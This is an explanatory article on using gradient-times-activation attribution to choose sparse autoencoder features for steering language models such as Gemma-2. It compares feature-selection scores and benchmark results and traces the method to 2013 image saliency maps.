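# Gradient attribution for choosing which features to steer: gradient times activation and its origin in saliency maps

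## Why is it hard to choose which features to steer?

Gradient attribution methods estimate how much each number inside a neural network contributes to a result the network computes. Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman applied the idea to image classifiers in 2013, to find the pixels that most affected a label. Researchers now also use it in language models to pick an internal feature to change when they want the model's text to have some quality, such as a positive tone or a scientific subject. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which cites the 2013 work as the source of the method, scores each feature by multiplying a gradient by an activation, and then changes the feature with the highest score.

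### Activations and features

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers, the activation vector, which passes through a stack of layers. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google used in many of the experiments below, has 26 layers and vectors of 2,304 numbers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

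A single entry of the vector is often hard to interpret, because it can respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that rewrites the vector in more readable terms. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a much longer list of feature activations *f*:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

The decoder turns that list back into an approximation of the original vector:

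$$\hat{x}(f) = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

The matrices *W* and the offsets *b* are learned. The function σ sets low values to zero, so every feature activation is zero or positive. The SAE is trained to reconstruct *x* accurately while keeping most activations at zero. For each token, it therefore approximates *x* as a fixed offset plus a short sum. Each term in the sum is one feature's activation multiplied by that feature's decoder direction, which is its column in *W_dec*. One feature might be active on words about hair, another on the past tense.

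The dictionaries are large. Lieberum and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, released more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, each with between about 16,000 and about one million features. Together they have more than 30 million features, though many probably overlap. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor set for the Gemma 3 models, with SAEs in the same range of sizes.

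### Probes, logits and gradients

SAE features come without labels. A probe works the other way round: it starts from a labelled concept and looks for it in the activations. A binary linear probe multiplies an activation vector *h* by a learned set of weights *w* and adds a constant:

$$\text{logit} = w \cdot h + b$$

The logit is the log-odds of the concept. A logit of 0 means even odds, and a logit of 2 corresponds to a probability of about 88%. Mueller and colleagues trained one such probe for each concept value in their data, including past tense, passive voice and positive sentiment. The probes detected their respective concepts with near-perfect accuracy.

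Suppose a probe sits at the end of the model and an SAE sits in the middle. The probe's logit then depends on every feature activation in the SAE through the layers in between. The gradient of the logit with respect to one feature's activation is how fast the logit changes as that activation changes. If the gradient is 0.5, raising the activation by 0.1 raises the logit by about 0.05. This estimate is reliable only for small changes, because the layers in between are nonlinear, so the gradient can change with the activation.

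Software computes gradients by backpropagation. It first runs the model forward and stores the intermediate values. It then works back from the logit, using the chain rule to compute each layer's derivative from that of the layer after it. When this backward pass reaches the SAE, it produces the derivatives for all the features at once.

### Steering and ablation

Steering means changing a feature's activation while the model is running. The researcher encodes the activation vector, replaces the activation *f_i* of the chosen feature with a new value *v*, decodes the result and lets the remaining layers continue from there. Mueller and colleagues set *v* to five times the highest activation that the feature had reached on their training data. An SAE never reconstructs a vector perfectly, so they also add the reconstruction error back in. With that correction everything cancels except the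 intended change:

$$\tilde{h} = h + (v - f_i)\,d_i$$

Here *d_i* is the feature's decoder direction. Steering with one feature therefore amounts to pushing the activation vector some distance along one fixed direction.

Ablation is the same operation with *v* set to zero or to the feature's average activation. It measures how much the model's current output depends on the feature. Ablating a feature to zero has no effect on a token where it is already inactive, but steering can switch it on there. Steering a feature can therefore change the output a great deal even in a sentence where ablating it changes nothing.

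### The cost of testing every feature

The direct way to find a good feature is to steer with each one and look at the text, but this requires generating many answers. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had the model answer five instructions at each of six steering strengths for every feature they tested, picked the best strength, and then evaluated it on five more instructions. That makes at least 35 answers of up to 128 tokens per feature, which another language model graded. They tested 100 features from each SAE, out of about 16,000. Testing every feature in a single SAE would have taken more than half a million answers.

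Measuring a single number, such as a probe's logit, instead of generating text reduces the computation per test, but it still requires one forward pass per feature per example. With 1,000 example sentences and 16,384 features, that is over 16 million forward passes. A backward pass takes roughly twice the computation of a forward pass, but it gives the gradient for every feature at once. Gradients for 1,000 sentences therefore take 1,000 forward passes and 1,000 backward passes, whether the SAE has 16,000 features or a million.

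### Why the best detector may not steer

A researcher can use even less compute by skipping gradients, running the SAE over labelled text, and picking the feature whose activation best tracks the concept. Mueller and colleagues used this method by default in their experiments.

Detecting a concept and producing it depend on different parts of the system. A feature's activation comes from the encoder, which compares the incoming vector with a learned pattern. The effect of changing that activation depends on the feature's decoder direction and how the later layers use it. So a feature can detect the concept perfectly and still have a decoder direction that the later layers barely use.

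*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering methods, gives direct evidence that choosing features that better detect a concept does not necessarily improve steering. A language model grades each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it contains the concept, whether it addresses the instruction and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so an answer that gets zero on any of them gets zero overall. Wu and colleagues first chose SAE features by their existing descriptions, then chose features whose activations best separated labelled examples. The second method raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the average steering score went from 0.165 to 0.157.

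A feature that is easy to describe is not much more likely to steer well. Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs on three models and compared their steering scores with an interpretability score, which measures how well a language model can use a feature's description to predict where it will be active. The rank correlation was about 0.30, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. This correlation is across whole SAEs, not individual features, so it is only indirect evidence about which feature to pick.

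### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, proposed an explanation. They distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text the model receives, from output features, which mainly affect the tokens it produces. (Aaron Mueller is an author of both this paper and the later one on gradient attribution.)

Both scores start with a list of 20 tokens for each feature. The list comes from the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion from vector to token scores directly to the feature's decoder direction. The 20 highest-scoring tokens are the ones the feature would promote most if it acted directly on the output.

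The input score measures whether the feature is active on those same tokens. For each feature, Arad and colleagues took between 20 and 100 sentences that activated it strongly and noted the token with the highest activation in each. The score is the share of these tokens that appear in the feature's list.

The output score comes from an intervention. They gave the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience," and amplified the feature by a large factor. They then found the token from the feature's list that ranked highest among the model's predictions, and computed

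$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

where *r* is that token's rank, *p* its probability and |*V*| the size of the vocabulary. The output score is *P* with the feature amplified minus *P* without. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the factor in brackets is close to 1 for any token near the top. In practice the score is close to the probability that steering adds to the best token on the list.

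Two features from Gemma-2 show the contrast. One, in layer 8, has a list of variants of "primary". It is active on that word in the input, with an input score of 0.82, but its output score is 0.000005. Steering with it at low and medium strength had no visible effect on a sentence beginning "She saw a". At high strength, the model repeated "school" over and over, as though the previous word had been "primary". The other, in layer 22, has a list of variants of "hair", an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At a well-chosen strength, the model continued the same prompt with a girl in the crowd whose hair was a mess. At too high a strength, it wrote only "hair".

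Someone selecting features by how well their activations track mentions of hair could easily miss the "hair" feature, because the tokens that activated it most were not hair words.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features in every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in between scored low on both. Few features scored high on both, and those tended to steer towards neighbouring words rather than the intended one. For example, amplifying a feature for "contact" made the model write about "lenses".

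Filtering by output score improved steering. Without filtering, steered texts contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the feature's list. Keeping only features with an output score above 0.9 raised this to 1.1 to 1.4, while removing features at random made no significant difference. Part of the gain came from discarding features from early layers, but filtering also helped within the later layers, where the unfiltered average was about 0.8. The test favors the output score, since the same list of tokens defines both the score and the measure of success.

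AxBench is more independent, because its judge grades whole answers against a description of the concept. Arad and colleagues ran it on 1,000 concept-feature pairs from layers 20 and 31 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. The table compares their results with scores that Wu and colleagues published for SAEs and four other methods. DiffMean steers with the difference between average activations on text with and without the concept. ReFT-r1 learns a steering direction from labelled data. LoRA fine-tunes a small set of added weights, and prompting instructs the model to include the concept.

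| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, published AxBench score | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, new run, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| DiffMean | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

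The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues report compares their filtered features with the published SAE scores. Their own unfiltered run scored well above the published scores, a difference they attribute to a different sample of instructions or to instability in the judge. Compared with that run, filtering multiplied the score by about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. Comparisons with LoRA or prompting also need some care, because the filtered averages cover fewer concepts. Each concept in the dataset comes with one feature, so discarding a feature also discards its concept.

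Later work supports the basic finding. Wang and colleagues applied the output score to their own SAEs, and steering scores rose on all three models, for example from 0.133 to 0.233 on Gemma-2-2B. Their own selector, which measures how much amplifying a feature changes the model's confidence in its next token, reached 0.328 on the same model. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts and used the output score as a filter. Their features steered nearly as well as LoRA, but not as well as prompting. Features matched by activation alone were also surprisingly good at producing the tagged concept, so activation has some value as a guide, at least with good labels and a strict standard for a match.

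The output score is slow to compute because it requires an intervention for every feature. Arad and colleagues report an average of six seconds per feature on one GPU. At that rate, scoring a single layer takes about 27 hours for a dictionary of 16,384 features and more than two months for one of a million. Wang and colleagues' selector also requires a separate forward pass for each feature. Both scores identify features that strongly affect the output, but the researcher still has to find the one that produces a particular concept, such as the past tense. Gradient attribution, which Mueller and colleagues tried because of Arad and colleagues' finding, estimates how much every feature in the dictionary affects a chosen concept's logit, using one forward and one backward pass per example.

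## How is the score computed from a probe's logit?

Mueller and colleagues describe the calculation in a few sentences of an appendix. It starts from one concept value, such as past tense, and ends with one feature to steer. As a list of steps, it looks like this:

1. Train a binary probe for the concept on activation vectors from the model's final layer.
2. Insert the SAE at a middle layer, and add its reconstruction error back in so that the model's output stays the same.
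3. Run an example sentence through the model, and store the probe's logit and all the feature activations.
4. Backpropagate from the logit to get its gradient with respect to each feature activation.
5. Multiply each feature's gradient by its activation.
6. Do the same for the other examples, and average the products for each feature.
7. Choose the feature with the highest average.

If *z* is the probe's logit and there are *N* examples, the score of feature *i* is

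$$s_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f_i^{(n)}\,\frac{\partial z^{(n)}}{\partial f_i}$$

where the superscript *(n)* marks the values for example *n*. For the moment, this treats each example as if it had a single token.

The experiments used Gemma-2-2B, with the SAE at layer 13 of 26, and Pythia-70M, a much smaller open model, with the SAE at layer 3 of 6. Both models' weights stay fixed. The probes are logistic regressions. Only about a quarter of the sentences belong to a domain such as science, so Mueller and colleagues discarded examples from the larger class until each probe had equal numbers with and without its concept.

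They put the probe on the final layer for this procedure, although the probes in their correlation experiments are on the middle layer. They also use final-layer probes to measure the results of steering because, they explain, the final layer better indicates what the model is likely to write. The same reason applies here, since the gradient from the final-layer probe to the middle-layer SAE has to pass through the layers that determine whether a feature has any effect.

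### Folding the SAE into the forward pass

A language model runs without an SAE, so its computation contains activation vectors but no feature activations for the software to differentiate with respect to. Mueller and colleagues took their solution from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which uses gradients to find groups of features that together produce a behavior, such as choosing "has" or "have" to agree with a subject.

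When the forward pass reaches the chosen layer, the software encodes the activation vector *h* into feature activations and then replaces *h* with

$$h \leftarrow \sum_i f_i\,d_i + b_{dec} + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = h - \hat{h}$$

Here *d_i* is the decoder direction of feature *i*, *ĥ* is the SAE's reconstruction and *ε* is its error. The right-hand side equals the original *h* exactly, so the later layers produce the same output. But the computation now runs through the feature activations, so backpropagation returns a gradient for each of them.

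The error term matters because some SAEs fail to capture much of the variance in the activations. The top-k SAE that Mueller and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B, for example, explained only about 78% of it. Without the error term, the later layers would receive a noticeably different vector, and the gradients would be those of an altered model rather than the original.

The error term *ε* is *h* minus the SAE's reconstruction, and if the software differentiates through that subtraction, every feature's gradient is zero. Suppose one entry of *h* is 10 and the SAE reconstructs it as 9, so the error is 1. If raising a feature slightly lifts the reconstruction to 9.1, the error falls to 0.9 and the sum is still 10. Marks and colleagues therefore apply a stop-gradient, which makes the software treat the error as a constant during the backward pass. The gradient is then computed as if the error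 stayed at 1 and the sum rose to 10.1, so it reflects the feature's effect on the later layers.

Marks and colleagues insert SAEs at many places at once, so they add a further correction for the distortion that the stop-gradient causes in the gradients flowing to earlier layers. With a single SAE, as in the procedure above, the backward pass can stop once it has computed the gradients for the features.

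### The gradient of a single feature

Raising *f_i* by a small amount *δ* moves the activation vector by *δ* times *d_i*. If *g* is the gradient of the logit with respect to the activation vector at that layer, the logit changes by about *δ* times the dot product of *g* and *d_i*. This is the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial f_i} = g \cdot d_i, \qquad g = \nabla_h z$$

At the final layer, the gradient of the logit is the probe's weight vector *w* for every sentence. The derivatives of the layers in between depend on the activations, so *g* differs from sentence to sentence. A feature can have a large gradient in one sentence and almost none in another, even though its decoder direction is fixed.

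The formula also lets a researcher skip the insertion by running the unmodified model, computing *g* by ordinary backpropagation and taking its dot product with every decoder direction. Marks and colleagues mention this alternative but do not use it. At OpenAI, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) use the same formula in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, and typically work with an SAE of two million features. For Gemma-2-2B and an SAE with 16,384 features, the dot products take about 38 million multiplications per token, which is little compared with running a model of more than two billion parameters.

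This gradient doesn't involve the encoder. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) point out in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that the encoder affects only the size of the change, through the activation that an ablation removes. This is convenient for the Gemma Scope SAEs, because their encoders output zero below a threshold and then jump to a positive value, and that jump has no usable derivative.

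An inactive feature can have a large gradient, because later layers might respond strongly if it were active, but its score for that token is still zero because its activation is zero. The Gemma SAEs that Marks and colleagues used have roughly 100 active features per token, so only about 100 of the 16,384 scores at any token are nonzero.

### What the product estimates

Hold the other features and the error fixed, and treat the logit as a function of *f_i* alone. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates this function by the straight line that touches it at the current activation. If the activation changes from *f_i* to some other value *v*, then

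$$z(v) \approx z(f_i) + (v - f_i)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial f_i}$$

Setting *v* to zero and rearranging gives

$$z(f_i) - z(0) \approx f_i\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial f_i}$$

The right-hand side is gradient times activation. The score therefore estimates how far the logit would fall if the feature were absent, as Mueller and colleagues explain in a footnote. A positive score means the feature raises the logit in that example, and a negative score means it lowers the logit. The estimate is exact when the logit changes linearly as *f_i* goes from zero to its current value.

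Marks and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, defining the effect of an ablation as the target quantity after the feature is set to zero minus the quantity before. For the same logit, their formula would give the same number with the opposite sign. Anyone who combines code from one paper with a selection rule from the other has to check the sign, because taking the maximum with the wrong sign would return the feature that most suppresses the concept.

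The baseline can also be something other than zero. Dupre la Tour and Mossing multiply the gradient by the difference between a feature's value and its average over a large set of prompts, so a feature that is absent from the text can still receive a score. They also skip the encoder and measure the feature by projecting the activation vector onto the feature's decoder direction.

Guo and colleagues give an example of a negative score. Gemma-2-9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". When they zeroed one feature, the probability rose to 0.403, so the feature had been lowering it. The gradient of the answer's log-probability closely predicted this change. They chose the example after seeing their overall results, so it serves only as an illustration.

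### An example with three features

A small invented case shows all of the arithmetic. Suppose an SAE has three features, and that the later layers and the probe together compute

$$z = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(f_1 + f_2 - 1) - f_3 - 0.5$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Features 1 and 2 raise the logit only when their sum exceeds 1. Feature 3 always lowers it.

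In example A, the activations are (2, 0.5, 0). The sum inside the ReLU is 1.5, so the logit is 3 − 0 − 0.5 = 2.5. Because the sum is positive, a small increase in feature 1 or 2 raises the logit by twice that increase. In example B, the activations are (0.5, 0, 1). The sum inside the ReLU is −0.5, so the ReLU outputs zero and the logit is −1.5. A small change in feature 1 or 2 doesn't affect the logit.

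| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: activation | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A: gradient | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| A: gradient times activation | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| B: activation | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| B: gradient | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| B: gradient times activation | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Average score | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Average fall in logit from real ablation | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Feature 1 has the highest average score, so the procedure selects it. Real ablations lead to the same choice but show a smaller effect than the score predicts. Zeroing feature 1 in example A lowers the logit by 3, from 2.5 to −0.5, while the score predicts a drop of 4. The logit falls by 2 per unit as feature 1 drops from 2 to 0.5, where the ReLU switches off, so removing the last 0.5 has no effect. The score misses this change in slope because it uses only the gradient at the starting point. The other estimates in the table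 are exact because those ablations don't cross the point where the slope changes.

Gradient estimates often have the right sign but the wrong size in real models too. Guo and colleagues zeroed single features in four combinations of model and SAE and compared the results with gradient predictions. The predictions had the right sign for 91% to 97% of the ablations that had any effect.

Steering moves the activation in the opposite direction from ablation, and usually much further. Mueller and colleagues set the chosen feature to five times its highest activation, which would be 10 for feature 1 here. In example B, that would raise the logit from −1.5 to 16.5, although the feature's gradient and score in that example are both zero. The procedure finds feature 1 only because example A is in the data. A feature that would steer well but never helps raise the logit in the examples would get no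 credit.

The scores also do not have to add up to the effect of zeroing all the features together. In example A they total 5, but zeroing all three features at once lowers the logit by only 3.

### A probe on the SAE's own layer

The calculation becomes much simpler when a linear probe reads the same layer that the SAE decomposes. Substituting the SAE's sum into the probe's formula gives

$$z = w \cdot h + b = \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot (b_{dec} + \varepsilon) + b$$

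The logit's gradient with respect to *f_i* is *w* · *d_i*, which is the same for every sentence, so the score is *f_i* times (*w* · *d_i*). The Taylor estimate is exact because the logit is linear in each feature. The average score over examples is the feature's mean activation times *w* · *d_i*, and computing it doesn't require a backward pass.

The scores now also sum to the logit minus the constant terms and the part that comes from the SAE's error. *Faithful Attribution in Vision Transformers via Feature-Gradient Gating* (2026) derives the general version for image models, in which the scores at any layer sum to the dot product of *g* with the reconstruction, excluding the decoder's fixed offset. No feature's score includes the part of the gradient's effect that runs through the reconstruction error, so if an SAE fails to capture a concept, its features can all have low scores even where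 the logit is high.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, use this decomposition to find the features behind a truth probe in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Their main ranking uses only the absolute value of *w* · *d_i*, without the activation. A feature can rank highly because its decoder direction lines up with the probe, even if it is rarely active on the statements in the data. *Gradient times activation* on the same layer would rank such a feature near the bottom.

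*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) uses a related score in a test of whether ablating a few features damages a probe for one concept and spares the probes for others. The score combines the feature's decoder direction, the probe's weights, and the feature's mean activation on two sets of inputs, one with the concept and one without. Comparing the two sets is meant to identify features that are equally active on both and so have no special connection to the concept.

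None of these same-layer scores involves a later layer. They measure how much a feature contributes to the probe's output, and a feature can contribute a lot to that output without affecting anything the model does next. Tiwari and colleagues compared their ranking with one based on the gradient of the model's own True/False answer, and the two overlapped only weakly. A same-layer probe therefore reintroduces much of the gap between features that detect a concept and features that make the model produce it.

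Mueller and colleagues also tested sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs), which learn from the differences between pairs of activation vectors. They trained the SSAEs on the final layer, the same layer as the probe, so the gradient for an SSAE feature depends only on how well its decoder direction lines up with the probe's weights. For the other SAEs, the gradient also includes the effect of the half of the model between the SAE and the probe.

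### Why the logit and not the probability

The probe's output is easier to interpret as a probability, *p*, which the sigmoid function computes from the logit:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dz} = p\,(1 - p)$$

By the chain rule, a score based on the probe's probability is the logit-based score times the slope of the sigmoid. That slope is 0.25 at a logit of 0, where the probability is 0.5, and about 0.0025 at a logit of 6, where the probability is about 0.9975.

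Using the probability instead of the logit would multiply every feature's score within an example by the sigmoid's slope, so their ranking there would stay the same. But the slope differs between examples, so sentences that express the concept clearly would contribute almost nothing to the average, and borderline sentences would dominate it. This matters for accurate probes, whose logits are often far from zero. In the example with three features, the slope is 0.070 in A and 0.149 in B, so B would count about twice as much as A. Features 2 and 3, whose average scores are equally far from zero with the logit, would average 0.035 and −0.075.

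Using the probability instead of the logit also makes the Taylor estimate less accurate. Suppose that zeroing a feature lowers the logit from 6 to 3. The probability falls from 0.9975 to 0.9526, a drop of about 0.045. Multiplying the gradient at the starting point, 0.0025, by the change of 3 in the logit gives an estimate of about 0.0074, roughly a sixth of the actual drop. Dupre la Tour and Mossing give the flat part of a sigmoid as an example of where attribution works poorly. Using the logit removes this flat part, since the probe's logit is a linear function of the final-layer vector. Flat regions inside the model's layers, such as the ReLU in example B, remain.

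Using the log-probability instead of the probability would only partly help. Marks and colleagues suggest the negative log-probability of the correct label as the target for classifiers. Its slope with respect to the logit has size 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of the correct label. When the classifier gives the correct label a logit of 6, that is again about 0.0025. When it is confidently wrong, the size is close to 1. This target therefore gives most weight to the examples the classifier gets wrong, which is more useful for explaining its errors than for finding the features that usually carry a concept.

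Doubling all of a probe's weights doubles every logit and every score without changing the sign of any logit. Scores from different probes are therefore not directly comparable, but this does not affect which feature scores highest for a single concept.

### Which tokens count

The SAE produces a full set of feature activations at each token in a sentence. For example, Mueller and colleagues' dataset includes the sentence "Unsuccessfully, the malevolent dragon damaged the corrupted land." A feature for the past tense might be active on "damaged", while a probe for the past tense might read the vector at the end of the sentence. The feature can still affect the probe's logit because the model's attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The logit therefore has a separate gradient for each feature at each token.

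Mueller and colleagues' description of the procedure leaves two choices open. One is which token vectors the probe takes as input. It can use the last token's vector, as Tiwari and colleagues do for a model that is about to answer "True" or "False". Marks and colleagues instead train their classifiers on the average of the vectors at all tokens. The backward pass then starts from every token at once, with the probe's weights divided by the number of tokens.

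The other decision is how to combine a feature's scores at different tokens. Adding them up gives

$$s_i = \sum_t f_{i,t}\,(g_t \cdot d_i)$$

where *t* runs over the tokens. Guo and colleagues show that this sum is the first-order effect of zeroing the feature at all of those tokens together, apart from the sign. Marks and colleagues use the sum for ordinary text and then average over examples. For sentences built from a fixed template, where the subject or the verb always occupies the same position, they keep the positions apart and treat a feature at two positions as two different things. That preserves more detail, but it does not produce a single score per feature.

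Dupre la Tour and Mossing average over the tokens of the prompt. If all the examples have the same length, the average and the sum rank features identically. Otherwise, the average gives each token less weight in a longer text. A feature that is active on a single word, such as a past-tense verb, would score half as much in a 16-token sentence as in an 8-token one, even if zeroing it had the same effect on the logit.

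Counting only the last token is simpler, but it can miss the feature. If the past-tense feature is active only on "damaged", its activation at the last token is zero, and so is its score. Guo and colleagues prove a similar result for a linear probe that reads a feature only at the final position. The probe predicts that ablating a feature that is never active there would change nothing, however large the real effect is.

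The first token needs separate treatment. Models such as Gemma receive a special marker at the start of every text, and Marks and colleagues found that some Gemma Scope features are active mainly or only on that marker. These features can have large effects on the output but are hard to interpret, so Marks and colleagues left them out when choosing features to remove. Guo and colleagues exclude the first position from their analysis. Without such a rule, picking the highest-scoring feature could select one that is active at the start of every text.

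## What did Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman propose in 2013?

Mueller and colleagues credit their gradient attributions to *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, in which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) investigated what an image classifier responds to. Their classifier was a convolutional network, which passes an image through layers of small learned filters and outputs one score per class. They trained it on 1.2 million labelled images from the ImageNet challenge, an annual image recognition competition with 1,000 classes. Its top five guesses did not include the correct class for 17.7% of the validation images.

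The paper describes two techniques. One generates an image from scratch that gets a high score for a chosen class, to show what the network has learned about that class. The other ranks the pixels of a real image by their influence on the score of one class, producing a class saliency map.

### From a linear model to a deep network

Simonyan and colleagues begin with a linear classifier. If *I* is the image written as one long list of pixel values, the score of class *c* is

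$$S_c(I) = w_c^\top I + b_c$$

Each pixel value has its own weight, and the size of the weight shows how much that pixel matters for the class. These weights are the same for every image.

A deep network has no such list of weights, because its score is a highly nonlinear function of the pixels. Close to one particular image *I₀*, however, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the score by a linear function:

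$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The gradient *w* now serves as the weights, and each image has its own gradient. One backward pass computes the derivative for every pixel.

A color pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, and so three derivatives. The map keeps the largest of the three after dropping their signs:

$$M_{ij} = \max_k\,|w_{ijk}|$$

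*i* and *j* are the pixel's row and column, and *k* runs over the colors. A pixel with derivatives of 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1 has a saliency of 0.7. Other researchers combine the three derivatives differently. For example, *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) uses a vector norm.

For the maps in the paper, Simonyan and colleagues made ten cropped and mirrored versions of each image, computed a map for each version and averaged the maps. Image classifiers of the time often averaged their predictions over ten such versions. Individual gradient maps tend to look noisy, as *SmoothGrad* (2017) points out.

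### What a high saliency means

Simonyan and colleagues interpreted the salient pixels as those that need to change least to affect the class score most. They expected these pixels to lie on the object.

Saliency measures how sensitive the class score is to each pixel, which can differ from how much the pixel contributes to the current score. For example, two pixel values that both have a derivative of 0.5 have the same saliency, even if one is 0 and the other is 0.8. Setting the first to zero would change nothing, while setting the second to zero would lower the score by about 0.4. Multiplying the gradient by the input would distinguish them, but the 2013 method doesn't do this.

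Dropping the sign makes sense for finding an object, because a pixel on a dog's ear can help locate the dog whether brightening it raises or lowers the "dog" score. The sign is essential for steering, because amplifying a feature with a negative gradient would lower the probe's logit.

### Why the paper uses the score before softmax

The network turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

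$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Simonyan and colleagues use the score *S_c* rather than the probability *P_c*. They explain this choice when they describe the generated images. An optimizer can raise the probability of one class by lowering the scores of the others, so the resulting image need not look much like the class. They also tried optimizing the probability, and the images were less clear.

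They don't repeat the argument for saliency maps, but a similar one applies. The gradient of the probability is

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial I} = P_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I} - \sum_k P_k\,\frac{\partial S_k}{\partial I}\right)$$

The gradient of a class's probability includes the gradients of all 1,000 scores. A pixel that raises every class's score equally would have a high saliency under the score and none under the probability. Choosing between the score and the probability can therefore change the order of the pixels within a single image. This can't happen with a binary probe, which has only one logit.

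### The localization test

Simonyan and colleagues tested the maps by using them to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet challenge. Entrants could guess up to five classes for each image and had to draw a box around the object for each guess. An image counted as correct if at least one guess had the right class and a box that overlapped the true one well enough.

A saliency map often highlights only the most distinctive part of an object, such as an animal's face, so a box around the brightest pixels could be too small. Simonyan and colleagues therefore used the map as the starting point for GraphCut, an existing algorithm that divides an image into foreground and background by color:

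1. Take the 5% of pixels with the highest saliency as examples of the object's colors.
2. Take the 30% with the lowest saliency as examples of the background's colors.
3. Run GraphCut to assign every pixel to the object or the background.
4. Keep the largest connected patch of object pixels and draw a box around it.

They repeated this for each of the network's five best guesses. The error on the test images was 46.4%. The winning entry, which learned from labelled object positions, had an error of 29.9%. Simonyan and colleagues' entry from the year before, on the same dataset, also learned from labelled positions and had an error of 50.0%.

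The result is good for a network that learned only from class labels, but it is hard to tell how much the saliency maps contributed. Some of the errors are probably wrong classes rather than badly placed boxes, given how often the network's five guesses missed the right class on the validation images. The 2012 entry used a different kind of classifier, so better classification could explain some or all of the improvement. The method also relies on GraphCut, and the paper doesn't report how well GraphCut does from a simpler starting point, such as the middle of the image.

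The test also assumes that the pixels the network relies on are on the object. If a network recognized boats partly by the surrounding water, an accurate map would highlight the water and lead to a worse box.

### Deconvolutional networks

A month before the saliency paper, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) described another way to trace a network's activity back to the pixels. Its deconvolutional network, or DeconvNet, starts from one activation in a chosen layer, sets the others in that layer to zero and runs the layers in reverse. The DeconvNet applies flipped versions of the original network's filters, and when it reverses a layer that kept only the largest value in each small region, it puts the signal back at that value's position. It also passes the signal through a ReLU at each layer, so only positive values continue.

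Simonyan and colleagues showed that this is almost the same as backpropagation. The steps for the filters and the regional maximum are identical to computing a gradient. Only the ReLU step differs. The gradient is blocked wherever the ReLU's input was negative during the forward pass. The DeconvNet instead blocks the signal wherever the signal itself is negative. The four possible cases, with invented numbers, are:

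| ReLU input on the forward pass | Signal coming back | Gradient passes on | DeconvNet passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| −1 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| −1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the ReLU outputs zero and a small change in its input has no effect, but the DeconvNet still sends a signal back. The DeconvNet's result is therefore not a derivative and can't be used in a Taylor estimate. Mueller and colleagues use the ordinary gradient. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* calls the 2013 method "Vanilla Gradient" to distinguish it from the many later variants.

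### Earlier uses of gradients

Simonyan and colleagues note that a similar technique already existed. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009), Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues explained a classifier's decision about one data point by the gradient of the class probability at that point. They kept the gradient's signs, so their explanations also show which way to change each input.

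In one experiment, they changed small images of handwritten twos and eights step by step along the gradient towards the other class. Some twos gained the missing strokes and became eights, while other digits never reached the other class.

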